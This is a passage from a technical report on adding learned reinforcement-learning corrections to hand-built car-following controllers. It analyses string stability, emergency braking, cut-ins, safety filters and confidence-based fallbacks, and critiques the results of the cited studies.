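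The property they prove is also weaker than string stability as defined earlier. The nominal controller alone does not amplify the control signal from one vehicle to the next. Once the network is added, the proof limits the disturbance at every vehicle to a fixed multiple of the original. That multiple can exceed 1, so disturbances may grow somewhat, but they cannot keep growing with the length of the line.

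The experiment used three small vehicles on a track, one leader and two followers, with a nominal mass of 4 kg. The network had only one memory state and two nonlinear units. The table gives the root mean square errors when the leader followed a set speed profile.

| Error | Nominal controller | With the network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, first follower | 0.217 m | 0.128 m | 40.9% |
| Gap, second follower | 0.136 m | 0.119 m | 12.2% |
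| Relative speed, first follower | 0.063 m/s | 0.043 m/s | 32.6% |
| Relative speed, second follower | 0.056 m/s | 0.040 m/s | 29.6% |

Every error fell, although Delgado and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The experiment had only two followers, so it provides little evidence about string stability. The second follower's gap error was 63 per cent of the first's with the nominal controller and 93 per cent with the network. This ratio rose mainly because the first follower improved so much, and the rise does not mean that the line amplified disturbances. But with the network, the error barely shrank from the first follower to the second, so it is unclear what would happen further back.

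The proof also assumes that the engine and brakes deliver exactly what the controller commands, with no limit on force or on how quickly it changes. When the brakes reach their limit, the car responds as if the controller's gains were lower, which makes string stability harder to achieve. As a rough guide, the rule with K_d = 0.62, K_v = 0.37 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds fails the string condition once the car delivers less than about 80 per cent of the commanded acceleration. The guarantee is therefore least reliable in hard braking. It also covers only lines of cars in which every follower uses this controller, so it does not apply directly to traffic with human drivers.

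### Checking only the linear part

In the hybrid controller of Yue and colleagues, the linear part has its own stability proof. They use numerical optimisation to choose gains that damp traffic oscillations as strongly as possible while keeping the linear part locally and string stable. Deep reinforcement learning adds a second output to handle disturbances that the linear design does not account for. In simulation, the combined controller converged better in training, drove more comfortably and damped oscillations more strongly than existing controllers based on deep reinforcement learning.

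Yi and colleagues apply the frequency condition only to the output of the linear part, and a separate condition, based on recorded behaviour over time, to the learned output. The car drives on the sum of the two outputs, which the frequency condition does not cover. If the linear part damps disturbances strongly, the network may be able to weaken that damping more before disturbances grow, as with a longer time gap in the earlier example. But without a limit on the network's slopes or gain, nothing prevents it from weakening the damping too much. The proof therefore establishes only what the linear part would do alone. The evidence for the combined controller comes from simulations, in which it damped the disturbances tested.

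### Where each kind of stability comes from

The four properties introduced at the start of the report have different sources in a combined controller.

| Property | Main source | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training stability | The starting point and the learning algorithm | An untrained critic, or large random corrections early on |
| Local stability | The structure of the hand-built controller, protected by a gain limit | A correction that cancels the response to the gap |
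| String stability | The hand-built gains and time gap, protected by a stricter gain or slope limit | A correction that weakens the response slightly, or brakes at their limit |
| Collision avoidance | A safety filter | Wrong assumptions about the brakes or the vehicle ahead |

Starting the learned correction at zero has no lasting effect on local or string stability. Even with PPO or TRPO, many small updates can move the correction's gap slope past −0.22.

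Collision avoidance needs its own source because none of the gain conditions sets a minimum gap.

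## Where the combined controller fails in traffic

A string-stable car can still crash in an emergency. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The leader stops after 56 metres. The follower cannot brake harder than 3 m/s², perhaps because its designer set a limit for comfort, so it needs 150 metres to stop. Even if the follower brakes at its limit from the first instant, it hits the stationary leader after 5.3 seconds, at 14 m/s. It would have needed an initial gap of at least 94 metres to avoid the crash.

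This follower may still damp waves very well. With the gains of Long and colleagues, a time gap of 2 seconds and no standstill distance, 60 metres is exactly its desired gap, and it passes on only 71 per cent of a gentle speed oscillation with a period of 12 seconds. But in the emergency, the gap error and speed difference both start at zero, so its command takes about a second to reach the 3 m/s² limit, and the impact speed rises to 17 m/s. The outcome depends mainly on the brakes and the reaction time. A follower that reacted at once would just avoid the crash by braking at 3.9 m/s², while one that took a second to react would need 5.2 m/s².

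A stricter form of string stability does guarantee collision avoidance in car-following, according to the review by Korbmacher and colleagues. Under this overdamped string stability, disturbances die out along the line of cars without overshooting. For the linear rule, the review's conditions reduce to h·K_v ≥ 1, which also appears in the no-collision proof of Theodosis and colleagues. In the example, h·K_v is 0.74 for the follower, and raising K_v to 0.5 would meet the condition. The follower would still hit the leader, because the guarantee assumes the car can brake as hard as the formula commands.

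### When the prior is wrong

The IDM can go wrong when a car starts too close to its leader. For a stationary car, the formula reduces to

acceleration = a·[1 − (s₀/s)²]

which is negative whenever the gap s is smaller than the standstill distance s₀. With the parameters that Long and colleagues use, a car standing 1 metre behind its leader would start to reverse at 5.7 m/s². A human driver would simply wait for the leader to move off.

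Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) also show in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* that a car's speed can fall towards minus infinity within a finite time. The cause is the term (v/v₀)^δ, which normally holds a car to its desired speed. With δ at 4, this term is positive even when the car is reversing, so once the car reverses faster than its desired speed, the term pushes it backwards harder and harder. Their worked example uses a desired speed of 1 m/s and a time gap of 8 seconds, which are unlikely in traffic, so reversing itself is a more practical concern than this runaway speed.

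Such starting positions may be common in simulations with lane changes and slip roads, where a car can suddenly have a new leader close ahead. Simulators such as SUMO usually hide the problem by clipping impossible values. Albeaik and colleagues object that the clipped simulation may no longer correspond to any version of the model, so it may lack properties that hold for the original formula. They propose small changes to the acceleration formula that prevent negative speeds and keep the model mathematically sound. An engineer who uses the IDM as a prior should therefore analyse the version that the software runs.

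The cruise control of production cars would be a doubtful prior for a different reason, which is string instability. Gunter and colleagues found it in seven 2018 car models at both the shortest and the longest following setting. The models they fitted may even have understated the problem. In a simulation of the seven-car platoon test, the last car slowed to just under 15 m/s, but on the road it fell below 11.2 m/s.

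Most later tests gave similar results. The review by Korbmacher and colleagues describes string instability in five cars from four manufacturers at a Swedish proving ground and in ten cars at a Hungarian one. On public roads, seven cars with cruise control and lane centring drove almost 500 kilometres as a platoon. Lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions when speeds fluctuated. One analysis of several experiments found that long time gaps promoted stability, but *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that current cars may lack even platoon stability, a weaker requirement than string stability.

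Slow responses add a more direct danger. In the Swedish test, cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) cites field experiments in which the response time often exceeded the intended time gap. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower needs a time gap at least as long as its response time to avoid a collision. With a time gap of 1.2 seconds and a response time of 1.7 seconds, a follower travelling at 30 m/s is 15 metres short, minus its standstill distance. Production cars have separate emergency braking for such cases, but a controller copied from their cruise control would not include it.

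### When the correction is wrong

A network can also output the wrong correction in traffic unlike its training data. If the car's acceleration is 1 m/s² too high for three seconds, the gap shrinks by ½·1·3² = 4.5 metres, and the car ends up 3 m/s too fast.

An active prior reduces this loss because the linear rule counters the error by braking as the gap shrinks and the car speeds up. With the rule's usual gains and a 2-second time gap, a constant error of 1 m/s² in the correction shrinks the gap by only about 1.1 metres in three seconds. The gap shrinks by the full 4.5 metres if the designer has faded out the prior, or if the network's error grows as fast as the prior's braking, which can happen when the network's output is uncapped.

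*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, by Fang, Zheng and colleagues, shows how badly learned driving can fail in an emergency. The researchers trained several controllers in ordinary simulated motorway traffic. In the emergency runs, they made a vehicle 100 to 300 metres ahead brake to a standstill and stay there for three seconds. A learned controller without a physics prior crashed in 1.4 per cent of ordinary runs and 24.8 per cent of emergency runs. Another, with a physics-based prior that guided its choice of lane but not how hard it braked, crashed in 2.7 and 24.1 per cent.

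A cap on the correction cannot both leave the network enough room to fix a bad prior and prevent it from overriding a good one. Suppose the prior's acceleration can be wrong by up to 3 m/s². If the cap is 1 m/s², at least 2 m/s² of the worst error remains, however good the network is. If the cap is 3 m/s², a perfect network can remove the whole error, but a bad one can double it to 6 m/s².

The car from the seven-car platoon test shows how large a correction a bad prior may need. At its shortest setting, its fitted gap gain is 0.052, its speed gain 0.338 and its time gap 0.819 seconds. These values give a sum of 0.59 in the slow-wave condition, which requires 2. To reach 2 through the speed gain alone, the network would need to add 0.86 m/s² of braking for every metre per second of closing speed. With a cap of 0.5 m/s², it would reach its limit at a closing speed of about 0.6 m/s, and the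 leader in that test slowed by 2.7 m/s.

One possible compromise is an asymmetric cap that lets the network add more braking than acceleration. This would help when the prior brakes too little, but some priors brake too much, especially when another car cuts in, and the cap would then limit how much the network could reduce that braking. Extra braking also forces the cars behind to brake. Another option is to tighten the cap in unfamiliar traffic, but the car then needs a reliable way to recognise such traffic. A safety filter can catch some dangerous commands under any cap, but only if the filter's assumptions hold.

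### Dangers the prior has no input for

The linear rule and the IDM respond only to the vehicle directly ahead, so they can react late when another car cuts in. Suppose a car in the next lane is 15 metres ahead of the controlled car and travelling 5 m/s slower when it begins a two-second lane change. The controlled car could avoid a collision by braking at 0.83 m/s² from the start of the lane change. If the controller responds only once the lane change is complete, the gap is down to 5 metres and the controlled car must brake at 2.5 m/s². A further half-second delay raises this to 5 m/s².

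Once the other car is in the lane, the same formulas can command far too much braking. If it is travelling at the same 15 m/s but is only 5 metres ahead, the linear rule with a 2-second time gap commands braking of 15.5 m/s², and the IDM with the earlier parameters commands 29 m/s². The gap is too short, but it isn't shrinking, so gentle braking would restore it. A correction of 1 m/s² makes no practical difference because both commands would still exceed what the tyres can deliver. Zhou and colleagues list exaggerated braking during lane changes among the IDM's known defects. They also describe a version for adaptive cruise control that reacts less strongly to cut-ins. That version would be a better starting point for a learner.

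Cut-ins are a frequent problem for cars already on sale. *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a fact sheet from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports a road test in which the most common fault in heavy traffic was an inadequate response to a cut-in. This happened 199 times, or once every 8.6 miles on average, and the driver had to intervene in 179 of those cases.

Fang and colleagues argue that better formulas alone cannot fix this, because a deterministic model predicts only one future for each traffic situation, while human drivers may respond to the same gap by yielding or cutting in. The method therefore adds two generative networks trained on recorded driving from a motorway near Cologne. Each learns to produce output that a separate network cannot distinguish from real recordings.

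The first network predicts where the vehicles ahead will be over the next two seconds by refining an initial estimate from the IDM. The controller receives the distances predicted for one and two seconds ahead. The second network estimates how likely a human driver would be to change left, change right or stay in lane. The method combines this estimate with that of MOBIL, a hand-written rule that judges a lane change by its effect on the accelerations of the car and the vehicles behind it. One reinforcement learner then chooses a lane every two seconds, and another sets the acceleration ten times a second.

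The table shows what each part contributed in ordinary traffic.

| Controller | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL, no learning | 146.6 km/h | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 152.5 km/h | 3.4% |
| With lane-change estimates | 157.3 km/h | 2.6% |
| With lane-change estimates and predicted positions | 159.4 km/h | 0.1% |

Predicting positions removed nearly all the collisions that remained after the lane-change estimates were added. The full method's collision rate stayed low in harder conditions, at 0.3 per cent when traffic was 50 per cent heavier and 1.0 per cent in the emergency-braking test. Changing lane was probably important in the emergency test, because the car averaged 154 km/h and would need 183 metres to stop from that speed at its maximum braking of 5 m/s².

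The hand-written rules alone had no collisions in ordinary traffic, so learning improved speed there rather than safety. Fang and colleagues do not report how the rules performed in the emergency, which would be the most useful comparison. The speeds in the table are hard to reconcile with the published IDM settings, which include a desired speed of 130 km/h.

The experiment is a weak test of whether the method can infer drivers' intentions. The IDM and MOBIL control all the surrounding vehicles, so simulated drivers in the same situation do not show the differences in behaviour that motivated the method. Each prediction also starts from an IDM estimate, which uses the same formula as the vehicles being predicted. On real recordings, the predicted positions were wrong by 4.39 metres on average. If this figure refers to the two-second predictions, it is poor, because simply assuming that the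 vehicle ahead keeps its present speed would produce a 4.4-metre error only if that vehicle accelerated or braked at a steady 2.2 m/s².

### Simulated drivers who are too calm

*CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024) compared the accelerations of simulated IDM drivers with 172,000 car-following accelerations recorded on the American I-24 motorway. The recorded values extended to about ±3 m/s², but most of the simulated ones lay within ±0.5 m/s². The share of accelerations within this narrower range differed by 24 per cent between the simulation and the recordings, even though the simulated drivers included random noise.

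Part of the difference comes from the IDM's settings. Its maximum acceleration was set to 1 m/s², so without the noise the formula could not produce the higher values. Measurement error may also have exaggerated the extremes in the recordings, because small errors in a vehicle's position become large errors in its calculated acceleration. The 24 per cent figure therefore applies to this IDM setup and this motorway, and other settings could narrow or widen the difference.

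To make the traffic less predictable, Poudel and colleagues added sudden accelerations to simulated human drivers on a ring with 22 vehicles. When the gap was below 5 metres, a network trained on the recordings set the acceleration. At longer gaps, the simulator drew it at random from −3 to +3 m/s². These draws made hard accelerations as likely as gentle ones. Hard accelerations were rarer in the recordings, so the simulated traffic may be harsher than real traffic.

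The table gives results with one automated vehicle, averaged over ten runs. Time to collision is that vehicle's lowest value, except in the first row, where it is the lowest among all 22 vehicles. Required braking is the deceleration needed at the worst moment to avoid a crash.

| Automated vehicle | Time to collision | Required braking | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all IDM | 1.82 s | 1.62 m/s² | 988 |
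| Linear rule | 1.09 s | 1.42 m/s² | 1,031 |
| PI with saturation | 1.95 s | 1.89 m/s² | 1,343 |
| FollowerStopper | 3.99 s | 0.89 m/s² | 1,283 |
| Earlier learned controller | 2.39 s | 1.23 m/s² | 1,048 |
| CARL | 7.95 s | 0.36 m/s² | 1,242 |

PI with saturation gave the highest traffic flow but came within two seconds of a collision. A learner that builds on it, as in the method of Sheng and colleagues, therefore starts with a controller that smooths traffic well but can leave little time to react. The linear rule performed poorly, but its gains of 0.3 and 0.4 and time gap of 1 second give a value of only 1.1 in the slow-wave condition, so this result does not show that linear rules perform poorly in general.

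CARL's figures come from two controllers, one trained for safety and the other for efficiency, so the table does not show that one car can achieve both. These two controllers also receive a congestion prediction based on all vehicles within 55 metres, which the other controllers lack.

Testing only in calm traffic would have misleadingly ranked the earlier learned controller above CARL's efficiency controller on speed. Before the disturbances, it kept traffic moving at an average of 4.88 m/s, compared with 4.51 m/s for the efficiency controller. During them, the earlier controller's average fell by about a third to 3.15 m/s, while the efficiency controller's fell only to 4.02 m/s.

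This is a particular problem when a learner with an IDM prior is trained and tested among IDM drivers. The prior already suits how the other vehicles drive, and the correction is trained on few cases of abrupt braking. A low collision rate in such a test is little evidence of safety in traffic where drivers brake or cut in unexpectedly. Adding noise helps, but small independent errors do not reproduce the behaviour of a driver who deliberately forces a way into a gap.

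Waves also grow unrealistically in IDM traffic. According to Zhou and colleagues, speed fluctuations in platoon experiments grow quickly over the first few cars and then more slowly, whereas in the IDM they grow slowly at first and then ever faster. A simulation can therefore match the size of a wave at the end of a line of cars but make it too small near the front. A car near the front could then appear to damp waves well because it was never exposed to one of realistic size.

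### Delayed and lost messages

Connected vehicles also depend on information that can arrive late or not at all. With a 0.3-second radio delay, a car at 30 m/s covers 9 metres before it can respond to the leader's braking. A lost message can be worse. Suppose a car gets its leader's position and speed only by radio, and assumes the leader holds a constant speed whenever messages stop. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, the leader will be 4 metres closer and 8 m/s slower than the car assumes. With the gains of Long and colleagues, the linear rule would command 5.4 m/s² of braking if it had the true values, but it commands none because it lacks them.

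Losing only the leader's acceleration signal can remove string stability. In the earlier example from Yi and colleagues, the adjusted gains just met the slow-wave condition at a time gap of 1.1 seconds, with a sum of 2.02. Without the acceleration signal and its gain of 0.27, the sum falls to 1.48, and the car starts to amplify slow waves. With the other two gains unchanged, the car would need a time gap of about 1.4 seconds to regain string stability. At 30 m/s, that adds more than 8 metres to the gap while the link is down.

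The sudden change also makes the ride rough. If the leader is braking at 4 m/s² when the signal disappears, this car's braking drops by 1.1 m/s² in one control step. Over a tenth of a second, that is a jerk of about 11 m/s³. The braking increases just as abruptly when the signal returns.

Road tests reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues suggest how much a platoon loses when its radio link fails. In one test, four cars amplified disturbances under ordinary adaptive cruise control but damped them under the communicating version. Another experiment used communication to shorten the time gap to 0.6 seconds, compared with the usual 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. Cars following that closely have little room to fall back on ordinary cruise control.

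Shi (2023), in *Mixed Platoon Control Strategy of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, included lost messages in training. Each car uses data from several automated vehicles ahead, and the simulator breaks links when the radio signal is too weak relative to interference and noise. The set of vehicles sending data to a car therefore keeps changing, which caused the same kind of abrupt changes in acceleration. Shi added a mechanism that adjusts which data the controller uses to smooth its commands.

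In simulations based on recorded traffic, the resulting controller damped oscillations and worked in traffic situations it had not been trained on. These tests covered the kinds of link failure simulated in training. A long outage, or one that affects every car in the platoon at once, could still leave the cars too close together to brake safely using only their own sensors.

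## Safety filters and fallback to the hand-built controller

Designers often add either a safety filter or a confidence-based fallback to a combined controller, because a prior does not rule out dangerous commands. A safety filter checks every acceleration command before the car applies it. A confidence-based fallback lets the hand-built controller drive unless the learned one seems likely to do better.

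### The barrier condition

A filter needs a safe set, meaning the states the car must never leave. The designer describes it with a function B of the state that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. B is a control barrier function if the car can always choose an action that satisfies

B(next state) ≥ (1 − κ)·B(present state), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

A car that starts inside the set and meets this condition at every step stays inside. The constant κ is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up.

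If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that meets it, a method called action projection. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters both acceleration and steering this way.

For car-following, suppose the safe set contains every state with a time gap of at least one second, so that B = s − 1·v. A car is doing 15 m/s, 17 metres behind a leader doing 10 m/s, which gives B = 2. If the leader holds its speed and the car accelerates at a for a tenth of a second, the gap becomes 16.5 − 0.005·a and the speed 15 + 0.1·a. Therefore

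B(next state) = 1.5 − 0.105·a

With κ = 0.1, this must be at least 1.8, so a can be at most −2.9 m/s². If the prior and the learned correction add up to −1 m/s², the filter changes the acceleration to −2.9 m/s². If they add up to −4 m/s², it changes nothing.

With κ = 1, the filter requires only that B not be negative after the step, and here it would permit any acceleration up to 14 m/s². If the controller keeps proposing −1 m/s², the filter first acts after half a second and then has to brake at up to 4.0 m/s². The same effect helps explain why PERPL's barrier braked so late and so hard. A small κ avoids this, and with κ = 0.1 the filter never has to brake harder than the initial 2.9 m/s². But a small κ also makes the filter override the controller more often, sometimes in situations that would have resolved themselves.

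### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumed that the leader holds its speed. In the earlier emergency-braking example, the follower started with B = 30, far inside this safe set, but still crashed because it braked much less strongly than the leader. A one-second time gap therefore does not define a valid safe set for that car, because the set must contain only states from which the car can still stop in time.

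Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, calculate a safe distance from the reaction time ρ and the maximum braking of the follower, b, and of the leader, b_L. When the follower's brakes are no stronger than the leader's, it is

safe distance = v·ρ + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

At 30 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s² for both cars and a reaction time of half a second, this gives a gap of 15 metres. If worn tyres limit the follower to 6 m/s², it needs 34 metres, but a filter that still assumes 8 m/s² will allow 15. Another half-second of sensing delay adds 15 metres to the gap needed. Yan and colleagues read the other vehicles' positions and speeds directly from the simulator, so their experiments do not test the assumption about sensing.

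The filter also needs a rule for states in which no action is safe. In Yan and colleagues' design, the car can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, and a table lists which of these are permitted. When the car is too close to the vehicles ahead and behind and the other lane is blocked, the table permits only holding speed. This does not restore the gap ahead, so a permitted action can be unsafe. The robot controller in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) switches to a separate learned fallback policy when its filter finds no acceptable action.

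Li and colleagues enclose each vehicle in an ellipse and measure the gap between two ellipses along the line joining their centres. This can overestimate the distance between cars that meet at an angle, as they do in a roundabout. For example, two cars that each measure 4.5 by 1.8 metres and stand at right angles overlap at a corner if their centres are 3 metres apart both lengthwise and sideways. With the smallest ellipses that enclose the cars, the formula still gives a distance of 0.9 metres. The filter's minimum distance has to be large enough to cover this error.

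### Training with the filter on or off

Using the filter during training keeps the learner within the safe set as it explores, provided the filter's assumptions hold. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats the filter as part of the environment, so an algorithm such as PPO must store the action it proposed rather than the one the filter applied. Concentrating training on safe states improves sample efficiency, but the learner may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

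One reason is that different bad proposals may earn the same reward. In the car-following example, the filter changes proposals of −1 and +4 m/s² to −2.9 m/s², so both earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. One remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the size of the filter's change, which here is 1.9 m/s² for the first proposal and 6.9 m/s² for the second. This encourages the learner to move towards commands that need no filtering.

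Li and colleagues use the filter's output as a training target instead. When the filter changes the planned speed or heading by more than a threshold, they replace PPO's usual objective with one meant to move the policy towards the corrected values. The printed formula cannot be exactly what they ran, because it compares a heading with a curvature and has no square or absolute value to make it shrink as the two get closer.

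If the filter is off during training, the learner experiences the full consequences of its mistakes, including crashes, and its policy has to work without help. Adding a filter afterwards changes how the car responds to the policy's actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may attempt unsafe actions repeatedly. The paper also proves that training with a filter need not lower the learner's final performance.

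This favours using the same filter in training and on the road, as *Turning Safety into Competence* does so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter, but its supporting theoretical result holds for a perfect filter, which the learned filter only approximates.

### How a filter hides bad driving

A low collision count may be due to the filter rather than the controller. Suppose a filter fails in one of every hundred interventions because the vehicle ahead or the brakes do not behave as modelled. A controller that needs the filter once every 1,000 kilometres will then crash about once every 100,000 kilometres, while one that needs it every 10 kilometres will crash about once every 1,000. Neither controller will crash in a simulator where the filter's model is exact.

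Researchers should therefore report how often the filter acts and how the same policy performs without it. Long and colleagues report activation rates for PERPL's barrier, but the rates conflict with their description of the barrier. Li and colleagues report neither the filter's activation rate nor the policy's performance without it for their roundabout controller. In their design, PPO chooses a target speed and curvature, MPC follows them, and the filter checks the MPC's command. The table gives success rates in simulation.

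| Controller | Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | No | 67.50% |
| PPO and MPC | No | 63.75% |
| PPO and MPC | Yes | 77.50% |
| With a reference trajectory for the MPC | Yes | 38.75% |
| With tightening limits on tracking error | Yes | 90.00% |
| With both | Yes | 96.25% |

The four filtered controllers have success rates from 39 to 96 per cent, so the filter alone cannot explain the good result. We cannot tell from the table how much the filter contributed, because the filtered controllers also learned from its corrections. The paper does not separate collisions from other failures. Every rate is a multiple of 1.25 per cent, which is consistent with 80 runs. If there were 80, the two best controllers differ by only five runs.

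### Fallback by confidence

A filter checks a single command against a safety condition, while a fallback compares two controllers. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learned policy intervene only when a rule-based policy seemed to be in difficulty and confidence in the learned policy was high.

*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a method meant to guarantee that further training never makes the car drive worse. In simulations and on an experimental vehicle, the method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. It learns from data collected while driving and needs no lengthy training beforehand, so the car can start with the hand-built controller and let the learned policy handle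 more situations as evidence accumulates.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show in detail how such a fallback can work. Their simulated car turns left at a T-junction without traffic lights. The hand-built planner generates seven candidate paths, discards those that would cause a predicted collision and picks the cheapest of the rest, or brakes if none remain. Ten networks, trained on different random selections of the data, estimate the value of each action. The learned action replaces the planner's only if:

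- its average estimated value is at least as high
- a large enough share of the ten networks rate it higher
- both actions have appeared often enough in training in similar states

Each network estimates the value of taking an action now and letting the planner drive from then on. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that a car will do at least as well as the planner overall if it departs from the planner only where the true value of its action is at least as high as that of the planner's action. This guarantee can fail because the networks only estimate those values.

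With the fallback, success rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent over about 300,000 training steps and never fell below the planner's rate. The learned policy without the fallback did worse than the planner until about 120,000 steps. Each test had 1,000 attempts at the turn.

"At least as good as the planner" refers here to getting through the junction. Crashing and standing still for too long both count as failures and earn a reward of zero. A car could therefore crash more often than the planner and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as it got stuck less often. Zhou and colleagues do not report the two kinds of failure separately.

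The guarantee also depends on the networks' estimates disagreeing when data is lacking. The variance of their estimates was 0.005 in a state that had appeared 431 times in training, 0.013 in one that had appeared 38 times, and 0.017 in one that had never appeared. The last two are close, so disagreement alone is a poor way to tell scarce data from no data. This is why the third condition counts appearances, and removing it made performance worse. But the count divides each input into ten ranges, so even ten inputs give ten billion combinations. In traffic with many vehicles, almost every state would be new and the planner would do nearly all the driving.

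The engineer also sets the thresholds by hand. Requiring more of the ten networks to agree eventually reduced success, because the car used good learned actions less often. At the strictest setting, it never used them. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports the same outcome in reinforcement learning outside driving, where a confidence threshold of 0.90 sent every held-out decision to the fallback, so the results described only the fallback. A report on such a system therefore needs to include the share of decisions each controller made.

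### Correcting only what can still be saved

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, reverse these roles. An existing driving policy stays in charge, and a learned correction acts only when that policy is heading for a failure that the car can still avoid:

action = π(s) + g(s)·δ(s)

Here π is the original policy, δ is the correction and g is a gate, either 0 or 1, that turns the correction off or on. This is a form of residual learning. The original policy can be a neural network or an optimisation-based planner, so the method could also protect a hand-built controller.

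The gate depends on two sets of states. The original policy stays safe indefinitely from any state in the feasible set. It would eventually fail from a state in the recoverable set, but some sequence of corrections can bring the car safely back to the feasible set. Two networks estimate which set the car is in. The gate opens when the first network's feasibility score falls below 0.3 and the second network predicts that recovery is possible. It closes when the feasibility score exceeds 0.9. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching.

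Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them.

| | Original policy | With gated correction | Retrained by ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | – | 117 | 111 |
| Safe scenarios kept safe, of 1,464 | – | 1,451 | 871 |
| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The gated correction clearly works better than retraining the whole policy, which made far more scenarios worse than it improved. The paper reports a 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents, but the reduction is 43 per cent after counting the 13 scenarios that the correction made unsafe.

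In the published results, the gate never opened in 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, and in another 85 it opened but did not prevent the failure. It also opened in 85 scenarios that the original policy would have completed safely, and 13 of these became unsafe. The safety proof assumes that both sets are known exactly and that every disturbance leaves the car in one of them, but the networks learn the sets from simulated drives of limited length.

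In one scenario, the car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle moved into its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car braked harder and collided. The correction made the car accelerate and pass with about half a metre to spare. A filter that can only add braking could not have made this correction. But the method counts only collisions and leaving the road as unsafe, so its definition of safety does not discourage passing a red light.

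### Ordinary driving and the worst case

An active prior contributes to every acceleration, so it shapes ordinary driving, including how the car responds to small waves. A filter only limits the worst case and usually does nothing. For example, a gentle oscillation around a 2-second time gap stays well above a one-second limit, so the filter does not prevent the car from amplifying it.

A confidence-based fallback lets the learner take over first where data are plentiful, usually in ordinary traffic, and leaves rare situations to the prior. Most of the driving then no longer benefits from the prior's string stability, but the prior's weaknesses in emergencies remain. For example, if the prior crashes when a car cuts in, falling back to it in that situation doesn't help.

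The handover can itself be dangerous. Suppose the learner follows at 20 m/s with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, and the prior is the linear rule of Long and colleagues with a 2-second gap and no standstill distance. When the prior takes over, the car is 16 metres closer to the leader than the prior's target gap, so it brakes at 9.9 m/s² even if the leader's speed is steady. Yan and colleagues cite such jolts as a reason not to switch between very different controllers. Starting the prior at the current time gap and gradually lengthening that gap would avoid the jolt. A car with both a filter and a fallback should also run the filter last, so that it checks the prior's commands as well as the learner's.

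## Tests on vehicles and public roads

Researchers testing robots on a small track can change the controller and repeat the same drive. Motorway tests are closer to ordinary driving, but the traffic also changes between runs, which makes it harder to tell whether the controller caused a difference in the results.

### Robots on a small track

In *Traffic Control based on CARMA Platform for Maximal Traffic Mobility and Safety*, Li, Noyce and Huang (2025) tested a learned correction on three small robots, for a project funded by the US Department of Transportation. The robots followed a circular line about 7 metres long, with no human drivers among them. A central computer planned their movements with MPC and sent motor commands by Wi-Fi, and a neural network added a correction to each command.

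The structure resembles PERPL, but the learned part does not use reinforcement learning. The network adjusts its weights during the drive to reduce a mean squared prediction error. It is meant to compensate for effects that the physical model leaves out, such as motor friction and falling battery voltage.

The table gives the typical distance between each robot's planned and actual position, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

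| Robot | Physics alone | Network alone | Physics plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single robot | 28 cm | 21 cm | 4 cm |
| Platoon, robot 1 | 112 cm | 14 cm | 4 cm |
| Platoon, robot 2 | 53 cm | 12 cm | 9 cm |
| Platoon, robot 3 | 33 cm | 15 cm | 7 cm |

The combination of physics and the network is the most accurate in every row. Li and colleagues report that in the platoon it reduces error by 99 per cent compared with physics alone, but that figure is for squared error. In centimetres, the error is about 90 per cent lower than with physics alone and about 48 per cent lower than with the network alone.

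The physics-only controller may be an unnecessarily weak baseline. An error of more than a metre on a 7-metre track suggests a steady bias in the motors. Ordinary integral control, which keeps raising the command while an error persists, can remove such a bias without a neural network, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

Learning during the drive can also make control worse at the start, when the network has little data. In one of four simulated tests, the largest speed error was 1.7 m/s with the correction and 0.9 m/s without it. Li and colleagues trained the network several times and published the simulation results with the most balanced performance, so a typical run may be worse.

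The robot test measures how accurately a platoon follows a plan, but not whether a disturbance grows from one robot to the next or how the controller responds to a human driver ahead.

Other researchers have trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then tested them on scaled vehicles. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes one such test at a roundabout. A policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions reduced travel time by 5 per cent compared with one trained without noise. Later work found that training against an adversary worked better than adding random noise. Training conditions can therefore provide part of the robustness a car needs outside the simulator.

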